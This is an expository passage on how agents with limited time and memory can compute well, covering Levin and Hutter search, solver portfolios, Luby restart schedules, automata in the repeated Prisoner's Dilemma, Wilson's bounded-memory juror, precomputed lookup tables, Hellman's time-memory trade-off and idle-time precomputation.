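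*Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two programs. An agent that doesn't know which is faster on the problem at hand can run both at half speed, and will have an answer in at most twice the time the faster one needs. Levin search does this with all possible programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't have equal shares, and a program p that is l(p) bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the time. The search checks every output and stops at the first correct one. For every program p that solves the problem,

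time of search on x ≤ 2^l(p) × (time of p on x + time to check p's answer)

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a way to share time among programs that again uses doubling. The method comes from a textbook by Li and Vitányi. In phase i, every program p shorter than i bits gets 2^(i − l(p)) steps, where l(p) is its length in bits. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets 4. Each gets twice as many in the next phase.

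Levin (2026, a reissue of a 1984 paper), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, describes the search as trying possible answers in order of Kt. An answer's Kt is the smallest sum, over all programs that produce it, of the program's length and the logarithm of its running time. With base-2 logarithms, adding one bit to the program's length raises the sum as much as doubling its running time, so a 10-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps has the same sum as a 20-bit program that runs for 2^10 steps.

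The bound covers programs that nobody has thought of yet, and the factor 2^l(p) stays the same however large the input is. But the factor is huge. If a 20-bit program solves the problem in a second, Levin search may take 12 days. If a 100-bit program (about 12 characters of text) solves it in a millionth of a second, the search may take 40 million billion years. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program "unless k were enormous", and k is enormous for Levin search.

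An agent can reduce the factor by learning. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) develop Ray Solomonoff's 1980s idea of giving shorter codes to pieces of program that have been useful before. Each bit saved halves the factor. Suppose that 30 bits of a 50-bit program are a familiar routine that the agent can now call with a 5-bit code. The program shrinks to 25 bits, and the bound on the search time falls by a factor of about 34 million. Achille and Soatto show that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the information that past data and the solution have in common.

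### Searching through proofs

Levin search is a poor choice when checking an answer takes about as long as working it out. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers), which takes about 2n³ arithmetic steps by the standard method. Instead of checking answers, his algorithm looks for proofs that a program is correct. It starts with a program p* that correctly solves the problem, however slowly, and runs three processes side by side:

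- Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. When it finds a proof that some program p always gives the same output as p* and takes no longer than a time bound t_p, it adds p and t_p to a list.
- Process B gets another 10%. It calculates the time bounds on the list for the input x and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound so far, or p* if there is none yet, for 1 step, then restarts for 2 steps, 4 steps, 8 steps and so on, until a run finishes.

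For every program p that has such a proof,

time on x ≤ 5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

Doubling contributes a factor of 4, and process C gets 80% of the time, so the overall factor is 4/0.8 = 5. The numbers d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x.

In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies two n-by-n matrices in a number of steps that grows like n^2.81. Hutter's algorithm, given only the standard method, takes at most about five times as long as Strassen's method on large enough matrices, provided that the algorithm's formal system can express the proof. The same holds for any faster method with such a proof, even one that nobody has discovered.

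But the matrices would have to be far too large for any computer to handle. Hutter estimates c_p as 40 × 2^(L + 1) times a term that grows like L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. Even for a proof of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, c_p would be more than 10^300 steps. A computer running a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. On any input of practical size, process A finds nothing useful, and the algorithm runs p* up to five times more slowly than necessary.

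Hutter's constant has the advantage of being added to the running time, whereas Levin's multiplies it on every input. An agent with many inputs could also save the state of process A, which doesn't depend on x, and so add c_p to its total time only once. Neither method helps an agent with a realistic deadline unless the agent already has most of the answer in a short code or a short proof.

### Room for Blum's theorem

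Some functions have no fastest program (Blum's speed-up theorem), which seems to rule out a procedure that is always within a constant factor of the best.

Levin search's guarantee doesn't contradict Blum's theorem because it applies only when answers can be checked quickly. Suppose one of Blum's functions had a check that took no longer than any program for the function. Levin search would then compute the function within a constant factor of the time taken by any program for it. But by Blum's theorem, some program would beat Levin search by more than any constant factor on large inputs, which is a contradiction. So these functions have no such check.

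Hutter's algorithm doesn't contradict Blum's theorem because it considers only programs with a proof of correctness. If it is computing one of Blum's functions, there is a far faster program for the same function, but the formal system can't prove that program correct. This fits Hartmanis and Hopcroft's result that, when the speed-ups are large, no computer could list programs for the function so that every program for it had a much faster one on the list. Process A lists programs for the function, so its list must leave out some of the much faster ones.

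Blum's ever faster programs also get longer, because they contain longer tables. Hutter shows that an agent can match the programs that have proofs without this extra length. If the agent applies his algorithm to the shortest program that provably computes the function, the resulting program is only a fixed number of bits longer and has the same kind of time bound.

### Portfolios

An engineer can instead run only a few good programs at once, a collection called a portfolio. If five programs share a machine equally, the portfolio takes at most five times as long as the best of them would take alone. The factor is 5 instead of 2^l(p), but the guarantee covers only those five programs.

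Portfolios are most useful when their members fail on different problems. For example, a formula encoding the claim that 12 pigeons fit into 11 holes, one to a hole, is a standard hard case for programs that solve satisfiability problems. Methods based on resolution, a common type of proof, need exponentially more steps as the numbers of pigeons and holes grow. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) reports that at least one solver in a portfolio of three solves this formula easily. But a problem can also be hard for the whole portfolio. The same paper used automated search to design small formulas that would be hard for all three solvers, and the fastest solver took 12 seconds on the hardest formula.

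The methods in a portfolio can also build on each other's results. In *Non-Contiguous Channel Allocation in Multi-Beam Satellites* (2026), several methods of allocating satellite channels share the best allocation found so far. The portfolio did at least as well as each method alone on almost every test case. The evidence that it does better is weakest for one of the methods. The portfolio beat that method six times and lost once under one scoring rule, and beat it eight times and lost twice under another, but neither difference was statistically significant.

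### Starting again

When a procedure makes random choices, a portfolio can consist of many runs of that one procedure. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) gives the example of a procedure that finishes in one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. An agent that restarts it every second gets an answer in 100 seconds on average.

If the agent knows how the running times are distributed, the best policy is to restart after the same time t on every run. Its expected total time is at most t divided by the probability that a run finishes within t. If the agent doesn't know the distribution, it can use a schedule that Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published in 1993:

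1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...

After every two runs of the same length, the agent tries one twice as long. The first 15 runs consist of eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so whichever of these lengths is best gets a quarter of the agent's time. This share falls slowly as the schedule adds longer runs. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman prove that if the best policy takes an expected time of T, this schedule takes at most on the order of T × log T, and that no schedule can guarantee better without knowing the distribution. In the one-in-a-hundred example, this schedule takes about 315 seconds on average instead of 100.

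Amato and colleagues tested the schedule on programs that plan a robot's movements by exploring at random, where a few unlucky early choices can make a run extremely long. They ran 100 trials and averaged the time to find a path.

| Task | Runs in parallel | Without restarts | Luby's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a box through a hole in a wall | 12 | 117 s | 15 s |
| Reach into a cluttered shelf | 96 | 155 s | 58 s |
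| Cross a maze | 12 | 125 s | 319 s |

Without restarts, 33 of 100 runs failed to get the box through the hole within 3,000 seconds. On the shelf task, restarting every 3 seconds took 48 seconds on average, so not knowing the best restart time added only about 22% to the average time. But in the maze, running times vary little and no run succeeds within a few seconds, so the short runs are wasted. Amato and colleagues recommend restarting on some processors and running uninterrupted on others, which is a portfolio of the two policies.

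Achille and Soatto apply the same argument to language models, which may occasionally produce an extremely long chain of reasoning that leads nowhere. If every attempt runs to its end, the expected time could be infinite, even if most attempts would succeed quickly. They suggest Luby's schedule, or a search that divides time among several unfinished attempts.

The guarantee concerns the expected time to an answer, not the chance of having one by a deadline. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a paper on when to restart AI agents, warns that restarts may not improve the chance of success within a fixed budget. For example, a planner that always takes 10 seconds meets a one-minute deadline if it runs without interruption. On Luby's schedule, its first run longer than 8 seconds starts after 64 seconds, so it misses the deadline.

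## What can an agent do when memory is short?

A portfolio saves an agent from guessing which program is fastest, but the agent has to keep every program's unfinished work in memory. Unlike time spent computing, memory can be wiped and used again, but until then it stays occupied even if the agent is doing nothing with it. Memory also limits what an agent can learn, because an agent with little memory has to forget some of its evidence, whereas one with little time may fail to work out what the evidence implies.

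### Tit for tat in two states

The usual model of an agent with little memory is a finite automaton. It has a fixed list of states and starts in one of them. Its current state determines its act, and that state and what it then observes determine its next state. Unlike a Turing machine, it has no tape to write on, so its current state is all it remembers.

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) gives the example of tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. An automaton that plays it needs two states, "cooperate" and "defect", and after each round it goes to the state that matches the other player's move. A strategy that punishes each defection with three rounds of defecting needs four states, because it has to track how many rounds of punishment are left.

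An automaton with two states holds one bit of memory, and one with 1,024 states holds ten. Neyman gives the exact link between states and memory in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, where the smallest automaton for a strategy has one state for each different way the strategy might continue, across all possible histories. Tit for tat needs exactly two states because it can continue in only two ways, depending on the opponent's last move. Rubinstein calls the number of states a naive measure of complexity because it ignores how hard it is to work out the next state.

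### A fee or a cap

Rubinstein's players lose a small amount of their payoff in every round for each state they keep, whether or not they use it. This deduction undermines cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Neyman's cap on the number of states can make cooperation possible.

Suppose each player gets 2 in a round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. In Rubinstein's version, the game never ends, so two players using tit for tat would cooperate forever and average 2 each. But neither ever enters the "defect" state, so either can drop it and save its fee. A player without that state can't punish defection, so the other player can defect in every round and get 3 each time.

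Rubinstein proves that steady cooperation is never a solution, even if the fee only breaks ties between equal average payoffs. Players can still take turns exploiting each other, each getting 3 in one round and −1 in the next, for an average of 1. This works because each player keeps using both states. Rubinstein compares the lost threats to institutions and abilities that decay when nobody uses them.

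In Neyman's version, the game has a known number of rounds, say 100. Players without memory limits will defect in every round. In round 100, defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so both defect. Nothing in round 99 can change that, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Each player ends up with 0 instead of 200.

Now suppose that neither player can have more than 99 states, and both use tit for tat. A player could gain 1 by defecting only in the last round, but he would need 100 states to know when it had come, because every round looks the same while the other player cooperates. With 99 states, if he defects at all, he must first do so by round 99. He then gains 1 but loses at least 2 when the other player retaliates or when he makes up for the defection. Neither player can do better by changing strategy, so the two strategies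 form an equilibrium in which both players cooperate in all 100 rounds.

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman allows far larger caps. Let T be the number of rounds and k any positive whole number. If T is large enough and both caps lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from cooperating. With k = 10, each player averages at least 1.9 in this equilibrium, and the caps can be as high as T^10.

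Players with that many states could easily count the rounds. Roughly, the equilibrium prevents this by requiring them to remember long random sequences of moves, which leaves too few states for counting. Neyman shows that near-cooperation remains possible as long as the smaller cap grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. If both caps grow at a high enough exponential rate, the players can keep a separate state for every possible history, and the only equilibria are those of players with unlimited memory.

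Mutual defection is still an equilibrium under any memory cap, since an automaton needs only one state to defect forever. Neyman's result therefore shows that players with limited memory can rationally cooperate, but it doesn't predict that they will.

Some evidence suggests that people dislike keeping track of extra states. Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, paid people to carry out various rules and then asked how much they would pay to avoid doing so again. They were willing to pay substantial amounts to avoid the complex ones. Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, gave people tasks in which the best rule required keeping track of several states. Most used simpler rules, which often earned less. When a computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the best rules. This suggests that they could have found those rules all along but were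 put off by the effort of remembering.

### A juror with three states

Short memory also matters to an agent who has no opponent. *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2003) studies an agent who has to decide which of two possibilities is true, such as whether a defendant is guilty or innocent. The two possibilities are equally likely at first, and the truth never changes. The agent receives one signal after another, each pointing to the truth with probability ρ. Before each signal, there is a small chance η that the process stops and she has to decide. She gets 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong.

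With unlimited memory, she would count the signals on each side and eventually become almost certain. With only N memory states, she can't keep count. Wilson shows that if η is small, the best automaton arranges its states in a line, from most convinced of innocence to most convinced of guilt. It starts in the middle and moves one place up or down after each signal. At the ends, it ignores nearly all contrary signals.

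To see why, suppose ρ is 0.7 and the agent has three states: "innocent", "undecided" and "guilty". Once she has reached "innocent" or "guilty", she has to choose how to respond to a contrary signal.

If she never leaves "guilty" or "innocent" once she reaches it, her first signal determines her verdict, and she is right 70% of the time. If she always returns to "undecided" after a contrary signal, she can correct her mistakes, but she is often undecided when the process stops. When the defendant is guilty, she spends about 62% of the time in "guilty", 27% in "undecided" and 11% in "innocent". In "undecided" she can only guess, and half her guesses are right, so she is right about 75% of the time overall.

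Now suppose that she leaves after a contrary signal only one time in 100. She stays about 100 times as long at each end, but when the defendant is guilty, she still spends 5.4 times as long in "guilty" as in "innocent". However, she is now undecided less than 1% of the time and right about 84.4% of the time.

Leaving even more rarely would help slightly, but only if the process lasts long enough for her to go back and forth many times. The best chance of leaving therefore gets smaller as η does, but much more slowly. In the limit, her probability of being right is:

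1 / (1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(N − 1))

For ρ = 0.7 and a very small η, the three policies give these probabilities.

| States | Never leave an end | Always leave after a contrary signal | Leave very rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.0% | 75.3% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 84.5% | 88.2% | 96.7% |
| 7 | 92.7% | 94.6% | 99.4% |

More time can't make up for too little memory. A juror with three memory states will never be right more than 84.5% of the time, even after a billion free signals. Five memory states would raise that limit to 96.7%.

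*Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) recounts that Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover found an equivalent formula in 1970 for an agent whose signals never stop. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) explains that machines of this type can come as close to the limit as one likes. But when the signals never stop and the machine has three or more states, the agent can always do slightly better by leaving the end states even less often, so no machine is optimal. The small chance of stopping in Wilson's model removes this problem, and she proves that an optimal automaton exists.

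The best automaton also ignores weak evidence. Suppose there are four kinds of signal, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 if the defendant is guilty, and the same probabilities in reverse order if he is innocent. If the juror counts the first two kinds as evidence of guilt and the other two as evidence of innocence, each signal is right 70% of the time, and with three states she reaches the right verdict 84.5% of the time. If she responds only to the first and last kinds, she ignores half her signals, but each one she uses favours one side by 4 to 1, and she is right 94.1% of the time. Wilson proves that when η is small enough, the agent should ignore everything except the strongest kind of signal for each side. Waiting for strong signals takes longer, but the delay barely reduces the payoff in this model.

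### The biases that follow

Over a short series of signals, Wilson's agent seems biased because she gives too much weight to the first ones. With three states and ρ = 0.7, a single signal takes her from "undecided" to one end, where she will probably ignore the next several signals against it. Over a very long series, the effect of the early signals wears off, and she gives too much weight to the latest ones.

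Wilson's agent is also too confident at first and not confident enough later. After one signal, an agent with full memory would be 70% sure. Wilson's agent is 84.5% sure, because she can't tell whether she has just arrived at that end or has been there for thousands of signals. If she then sees many more signals for guilt than for innocence, her confidence stays at 84.5%. An agent with full memory who had seen ten more signals for guilt than for innocence would be 99.98% sure.

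Two such agents can also move further apart after seeing the same evidence. In Wilson's example, two agents consider whether capital punishment deters crime. Each has five states, from 1 (surely not) to 5 (surely). One starts in state 2 and the other in state 4. They read four studies, which find no deterrence, deterrence, deterrence and no deterrence, in that order. The first agent moves to state 1 after the first study and almost certainly stays there. The second moves down to 3, then up to 4 and 5, and almost certainly stays at 5. Both are now more convinced of their original views, although the evidence was evenly balanced. In Halpern and Pass's account of polarisation, Ann stopped reading to save effort. Wilson's agents read all the evidence without effort, but they have too little memory to store it.

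Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported a similar pattern in 1979. They gave the same studies of capital punishment to 24 students who supported it and 24 who opposed it, and most of the students became more convinced of their original views.

Wilson's explanation depends on the agent expecting a very long series of signals. Someone who knew that only four studies were coming should use a different rule. Wilson suggests that people rarely know when they will have to decide, so their memories may work well over a long series of signals but badly in short experiments.

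The result also depends on where the signals come from. Monte (2014), in *Learning with Bounded Memory in Games*, finds that an agent learning about an opponent in a zero-sum game should respond at random in the middle states instead of the extreme ones. Other models of memory also produce some of the same biases. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2026), in *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, assume that people recall a random subset of their experiences, which also makes them underreact to large samples. Underreaction alone is therefore weak evidence that people's memories work like Wilson's automaton.

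### When the truth changes

Ignoring contrary evidence is a bad policy if the truth can change. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2012), in *I'm Doing as Well as I Can*, study an agent who repeatedly chooses between a safe act and a risky one. The safe act always has a payoff of 0. In one of their settings, the risky act has a payoff of 1 in good times and −1 in bad times, and the times change with a probability of 0.001 per round. The agent never sees her payoffs. She receives a signal about whether times are good or bad only after taking the risky act, so she learns nothing when she plays safe.

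They propose a simple automaton with states numbered from 0 upwards:

- In state 0, it plays safe, but in each round it moves to state 1 with a small probability to see whether times have improved.
- In every other state, it takes the risky act. It can move up one state after a strong good signal and down one after a strong bad signal, and it ignores weak signals.

Unlike Wilson's automaton, it doesn't cling to its top state, because it has to notice when good times end.

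The signals have the same probabilities as the juror's: 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in good times, and the reverse in bad times. Suppose the automaton has two states, 0 and 1, and leaves state 0 with probability 0.2 in both good and bad times. In good times, it leaves state 1 with probability 0.1, so it takes the risky act in two-thirds of rounds. In bad times, it leaves state 1 with probability 0.4, so it takes the risky act in one-third of rounds. Its average payoff is 1/2 × 2/3 − 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17.

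In simulations by Halpern and colleagues, an agent with two memory states earned more than 0.15, and one with five earned more than 0.4. An agent who always knew whether times were good would average 0.5, since they are good half the time. An agent who played at random or always chose the same act would average 0.

With more states, the automaton is less likely to abandon the risky act after a few misleading signals, so it can test that act less often in bad times. Halpern and colleagues prove that its payoff approaches that of the all-knowing agent as the number of states grows, if changes between good and bad times become rare quickly enough. The automaton should test the risky act rarely, but still much more often than the times themselves change. Halpern and colleagues don't know which automaton is best for a given number of states.

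To compare the automaton with people, they use a contest run by Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth. Contestants predicted how people would choose between a safe option and a risky one whose payoff depended on other players. In the most successful model, people sometimes try the other option, mostly repeat their last choice, and reconsider after a surprise by recalling a small sample of past results. The automaton similarly explores from state 0, keeps its current act until it has seen enough strong signals, and uses its state as a rough record of recent signals.

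The automaton shares the main features of a model that predicted people's choices well, but this qualitative comparison does not show that it would predict them equally well. It does suggest that some apparently irrational habits, such as ignoring weak evidence and occasionally trying an option that has recently done badly, may be sensible for someone who can remember very little.

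## When does a stored table of answers beat working them out?

An agent with spare memory can save time by working out answers in advance and storing them in a lookup table, which lists an act for each possible input. When an input arrives, the agent only has to find the right entry. This looks ideal when time spent deciding reduces the payoff, because nearly all the thinking happens beforehand.

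At a 60% chance of rain, taking the umbrella is worth 5 to the walker and leaving it is worth 4, but working this out uses up daylight worth 2. Suppose she hears the same forecast every morning. If she does the sums once and remembers the result, she gets 3 on the first day and 5 on every later day. If she never does them and always leaves the umbrella at home, she gets 4 a day. The two policies have equal totals after two mornings, and calculating once is ahead from the third.

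### The break-even rule

A table pays for itself when

number of uses × saving per use > cost of building + cost of keeping

The saving per use is the agent's payoff with the table minus its payoff with the best procedure it could use instead. Time spent finding an entry reduces the saving.

In the primality bet with numbers below 2^40, a table needs one bit for each number, or 128 GiB in total, which fits on a single drive. To fill the table, a program can mark every number as prime and then cross out the multiples of each prime up to 2^20. It crosses out each number about three times on average, because many numbers are multiples of several primes. If we allow five steps for each number in the table, building it takes about 5.5 trillion steps.

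Without a table, a program that divides n by every whole number up to its square root needs about a million divisions in the worst case. If a division counts as one step, the table breaks even after about five million such questions. But this figure depends on which method the agent would have used without the table.

| Procedure without the table | Steps per question | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|
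| Divide by every number up to the square root (worst case) | 1,050,000 | 5.2 million |
| Divide only by primes up to the square root (worst case) | 82,000 | 67 million |
| Divide by every number up to the square root (n drawn at random) | about 31,000 | about 180 million |
| A modern primality test | about 250 | about 22 billion |

Dividing only by primes requires a list of primes, which is itself a small table. It has 2^20 entries and takes up 128 KiB, a millionth of the full table's space. Building it takes about 5 million steps and saves over 960,000 divisions on each of the hardest questions, so it saves work overall after six of them. Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, calls stored partial work of this kind "platform knowledge". The agent does part of a calculation in advance and finishes it when the problem arrives.

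Counting steps can also exaggerate the saving. In the $2 version of the bet, with a charge of one cent per division, the best procedure without a table was the short test with ten primes, worth $1.30. An agent who pays a cent to look up an entry in the table earns $1.99, or 69 cents more per question. Full trial division would have cost hundreds of dollars, but the agent would never have chosen it, so the table doesn't save that amount. If each step in building the table also costs a cent, the table costs $55 billion, and it takes 80 billion questions to recover that. If each step costs a millionth of a cent, 80,000 questions are enough.

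### Tables that never pay

A stored table saves no time, however many questions it answers, if looking up an answer is no faster than working it out. A solid-state drive needs about 50 to 100 microseconds to fetch one item, while a modern computer can test a 40-bit number for primality in a few microseconds. The 128 GiB table therefore helps such a computer only if it fits in faster memory.

*H-BRICK* (2026) reports results for an index that helps a program check whether a route leads from one square of a map to another. In the most favourable setting, it took 46 to 392 queries, depending on the map, for the index to save as much time as building it had taken. In less favourable settings, this took up to 57,581 queries. On one map, the index often never saved that much time, because a query with it took at least as long as a fresh search.

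A table also has no entry for an input its builder left out. Someone with a primality table that stops at 2^40 can't use it to look up the prime 2^40 + 15, but trial division takes no longer for that number than for a prime just below the limit. Extending the table soon becomes impossible. A table for all 256-bit numbers would need more than 10^77 bits, and Earth has only about 10^50 atoms. A modern primality test can still check a 256-bit number in milliseconds.

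### The cost of keeping answers up to date

Whether a number is prime never changes, but the answers to most questions do. *RAG Deserves an Index* (2026) includes the cost of updating in a break-even formula for systems in which a language model answers questions about a collection of documents. The system can interpret the documents afresh for each question, or it can prepare organised notes in advance and read those. Let N be the number of documents and W the number of later changes. Preparing one document costs c_c, absorbing one change costs c_m, interpreting the documents afresh costs c_q per question, and reading the notes costs c_r. The notes break even after R* questions, where

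R* = (N × c_c + W × c_m) / (c_q − c_r)

In one test, preparing 500 documents took about 26.3 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. If the prepared notes save 10,000 tokens per question and the documents never change, the notes break even after 2,630 questions. If the documents change 1,000 times and each update takes 5,000 tokens, breaking even takes 3,130 questions. A designer can also do this calculation for each document separately and prepare only the ones that people are likely to ask about often.

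Updating stored results may be harder than the formula suggests. According to Zhang, a system can delete just the results that a change affects if it has recorded which facts each result depends on, but it may have to rebuild a summary from scratch if the summary reflects an outdated fact without any record of it.

*MemoryCPT* (2026) describes a memory store for language models that costs 2.6 cents per question if it answers only one, and about 0.06 cents per question if it answers a hundred. The average always falls when a fixed cost is spread over more uses, so the drop doesn't show that the store saves money. It saves money only if answering the same questions without it would cost more.

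### Storing part of the table

An agent can store some answers and work out the rest. Horvitz (1989), in *Rational Metareasoning and Compilation for Optimizing Decisions under Bounded Resources*, argues for combining deliberation with actions worked out in advance, which computer scientists call compiled actions. Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz (1989), in *The Compilation of Decision Models*, show how to compare the two approaches for a program deciding whether to treat a patient.

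The program has m findings about the patient, each of which is present or absent. To compute its recommendation, it gives each finding a weight according to how strongly it favours the disease, adds up the weights, and recommends treatment if the total is above a threshold. To compile the decision instead, the designer picks n of the findings and stores the best act for each of their 2^n combinations. Over the life of the system, either method is worth

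r × (value of the recommendations − cost of delay) − cost of memory

where r is, roughly, the number of patients. The table is faster, but it usually ignores some of the evidence, and every extra finding doubles its size.

In this example with invented numbers, two diagnoses are equally likely, and each of 15 independent findings points to the right decision 70% of the time. A right decision is worth 1. Delay lowers the payoff by 0.005 per finding for the program that computes and by 0.001 for the one with a table. Each item in memory subtracts 0.01 from the total payoff over the life of the system.

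| Method | 100 patients | 1,000 patients | 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute with all 15 findings | **87** | 875 | 8,750 |
| Table for 7 findings (128 entries) | 85 | 866 | 8,668 |
| Table for 11 findings (2,048 entries) | 71 | **890** | 9,087 |
| Table for 13 findings (8,192 entries) | 11 | 843 | **9,164** |
| Table for 15 findings (32,768 entries) | −234 | 607 | 9,022 |

With few patients, the program should compute. With more patients, it should use a table, and the best table gets larger as the number of patients grows. The complete table gives the same recommendations as the full computation, but it isn't the best choice in any of the three cases, because the last few findings add little accuracy and a lot of memory. (The formula leaves out the cost of building the table, which a designer could add to the cost of memory.)

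Heckerman and colleagues applied their method to several made-up patterns of evidence. A table covering about 16 findings lost less than 1% of the value when a few findings were strong, but it had to cover about 50 to do as well when most of the evidence was weak. At one bit per entry, the first table takes up 8 KiB and the second 128 TiB.

They suggest choosing the findings by adding one at a time for as long as the total value rises, but warn that this can stop too early. In the example above, it would stop after one finding, because a second can at most produce a tie. Looking a few findings ahead avoids this problem. They also describe decision trees, which save memory by leaving out combinations that make no difference. If one finding is enough to justify treatment, that branch of the tree ends in treatment and needs no entries for the other findings.

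An agent can also store answers only for the inputs it expects to meet often. If 10 of 1,000 possible questions make up half of those people ask, storing those 10 answers saves half the computation with 1% of the memory a full table would need. *Principles and applications of continual computation* (Horvitz, 2001) defines the value of a stored result as the probability of needing it times the improvement it would bring. Choosing the best set of results for a limited memory is a knapsack problem, and so NP-complete, but a program can get a reasonable answer by favouring results with the most value per unit of memory. This can go wrong when results are large. Suppose an agent has 10 units of memory and three results it could store. One takes up 6 units and is worth 7, and the other two each take up 5 units and are worth 5. The first has the most value per unit, but storing it leaves no room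 for either of the others, which together are worth 10.

### Hellman's trade-off

Codebreaking allows a finer choice between time and memory. Suppose a cipher has N possible keys, and an attacker can obtain the encrypted form of a message that he has chosen. He could try all N keys each time he wants to break one. Or he could encrypt the message with every key beforehand, store the N results, and look up each key in about one step. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, found a method in between:

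1. Define a function f that turns one key into another. It encrypts the chosen message with the key, then trims the result to the length of a key.
2. Beforehand, pick m random keys and apply f to each of them t times, which produces m chains of keys. Store only the first and last key of each chain.
3. To break a key, trim the intercepted text and keep applying f until the result matches a stored last key.
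4. Go back to the first key of that chain and recompute the chain. The key that comes just before the trimmed text is the likely answer, and a quick test confirms it.

Chains sometimes run into each other and are identical from then on, so one table of chains can't usefully cover all the keys. Hellman therefore builds about t tables, each with a different way of trimming. The method uses M = m × t units of memory and T = t² steps to break a key, with m × t² = N. It follows that

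T × M² = N²

If there are a trillion keys, the attacker can set m and t to 10,000 each. Both the memory and the number of steps are then 100 million instead of a trillion. Doubling the memory cuts the time to a quarter.

These figures ignore constant factors, and the method can miss a key. Hellman tried it on a cut-down cipher with 1,024 keys, using 20 tables, each with ten chains of ten steps, and the tables covered 81% of the keys. Oechslin's later version, in *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, halves the calculations needed to break a key.

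The preparation still takes about N steps, which the formula leaves out because the attacker can do them at leisure. For the Data Encryption Standard, a widely used American cipher with 2^56 keys, Hellman estimated that a $4 million machine could do the preparation in about a year and then break 100 keys a day. Over five years of full use, each key broken would cost about $25, compared with an estimated $5,000 if the attacker tried every possible key. By the break-even rule, the machine would pay for itself after about 800 keys, or eight days of full use.

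An attacker with only a few keys to break would do better without the tables. They work only for the message chosen beforehand, and Hellman notes that some ways of using the cipher make them useless even though trying every key would still succeed. His trade-off does not apply to the primality bet, because his method finds an input that produces a known output, and the player already has the input.

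### Chess endings and stored reflexes

Chess programs use computation and tables together. An endgame tablebase stores the result of perfect play for every position with up to a certain number of pieces. A program builds it backwards, starting from checkmate positions, then finding the positions from which a player can force one of those, and so on.

The widely used Syzygy tablebases, which reached seven pieces in 2018, show how quickly such tables grow. The tables for up to five pieces take up less than 1 GB, the six-piece tables about 150 GB, and the seven-piece tables about 18 TB. Each extra piece multiplies the size by more than 100, so at that rate the ten-piece tables would need at least 18 million TB. A game starts with 32 pieces, so the program has to search for most of the game, but it can stop searching a line of play as soon as captures bring it down to seven pieces.

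Some stored responses are useful even though they don't solve the problem, because they reduce the harm done by taking time to compute a solution. Horvitz gives the example of a patient who is losing blood after an injury. Doctors replace the lost fluid by reflex, which keeps up the patient's blood pressure while they look for the source of the bleeding.

### Computing in idle time

An agent gives up the least by precomputing answers when it has nothing else to do. Horvitz remarked in 1990 that ideal agents might turn out to be "anxiety-ridden reasoners", who spend their spare time preparing for likely problems. In his 2001 paper, he considers which problem an agent should prepare for first if it doesn't know how much idle time it has.

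Suppose an agent can start work before the next problem arrives, and that problem will be A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 or C with probability 0.1. Solving them takes 100, 10 and 5 seconds. Each second of work on A reduces the expected delay by 0.6 seconds, while a second on B reduces it by only 0.3. The agent should therefore work on A until it is solved, then on B, then on C, even though A takes the longest. Horvitz proves that working in order of probability, highest first, minimizes the expected delay however long each problem takes to solve. If delay is more harmful for some problems, the agent should multiply each probability by the harm from a second's delay. If that harm is five times as great for B as for the others, B comes first, since 0.3 × 5 is more than 0.6.

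The theorem assumes that the agent can resume a half-finished calculation, that it has enough memory for all its partial results, and that delay reduces the payoff but there is no deadline. If the agent had 10 seconds of idle time and then had to answer at once, it should prepare for B, which would give it an answer 30% of the time. Spending the 10 seconds on A would leave it without an answer to any problem. An agent also can't prepare for a problem it hasn't thought of, though it can set aside some probability for such problems.

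According to *IdleSpec* (2026), language models working on a set of machine-learning tasks spent more than 12.5 times as long waiting for other programs to run as they spent reasoning. Models also wait for their users. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Lin, Snell and colleagues tested whether a model can use such waiting time to prepare for questions. They split mathematics problems into a background and a question, and had the model write down whatever it could infer from the background before it saw the question.

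One of the backgrounds describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a pile. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. Before the question arrives, a model can work out that Bob wins with best play exactly when dividing the number of tokens by 5 leaves a remainder of 0 or 2. If the question is then how many pile sizes from 1 to 2,024 let Bob win, the model has little left to do but count them, which gives 809.

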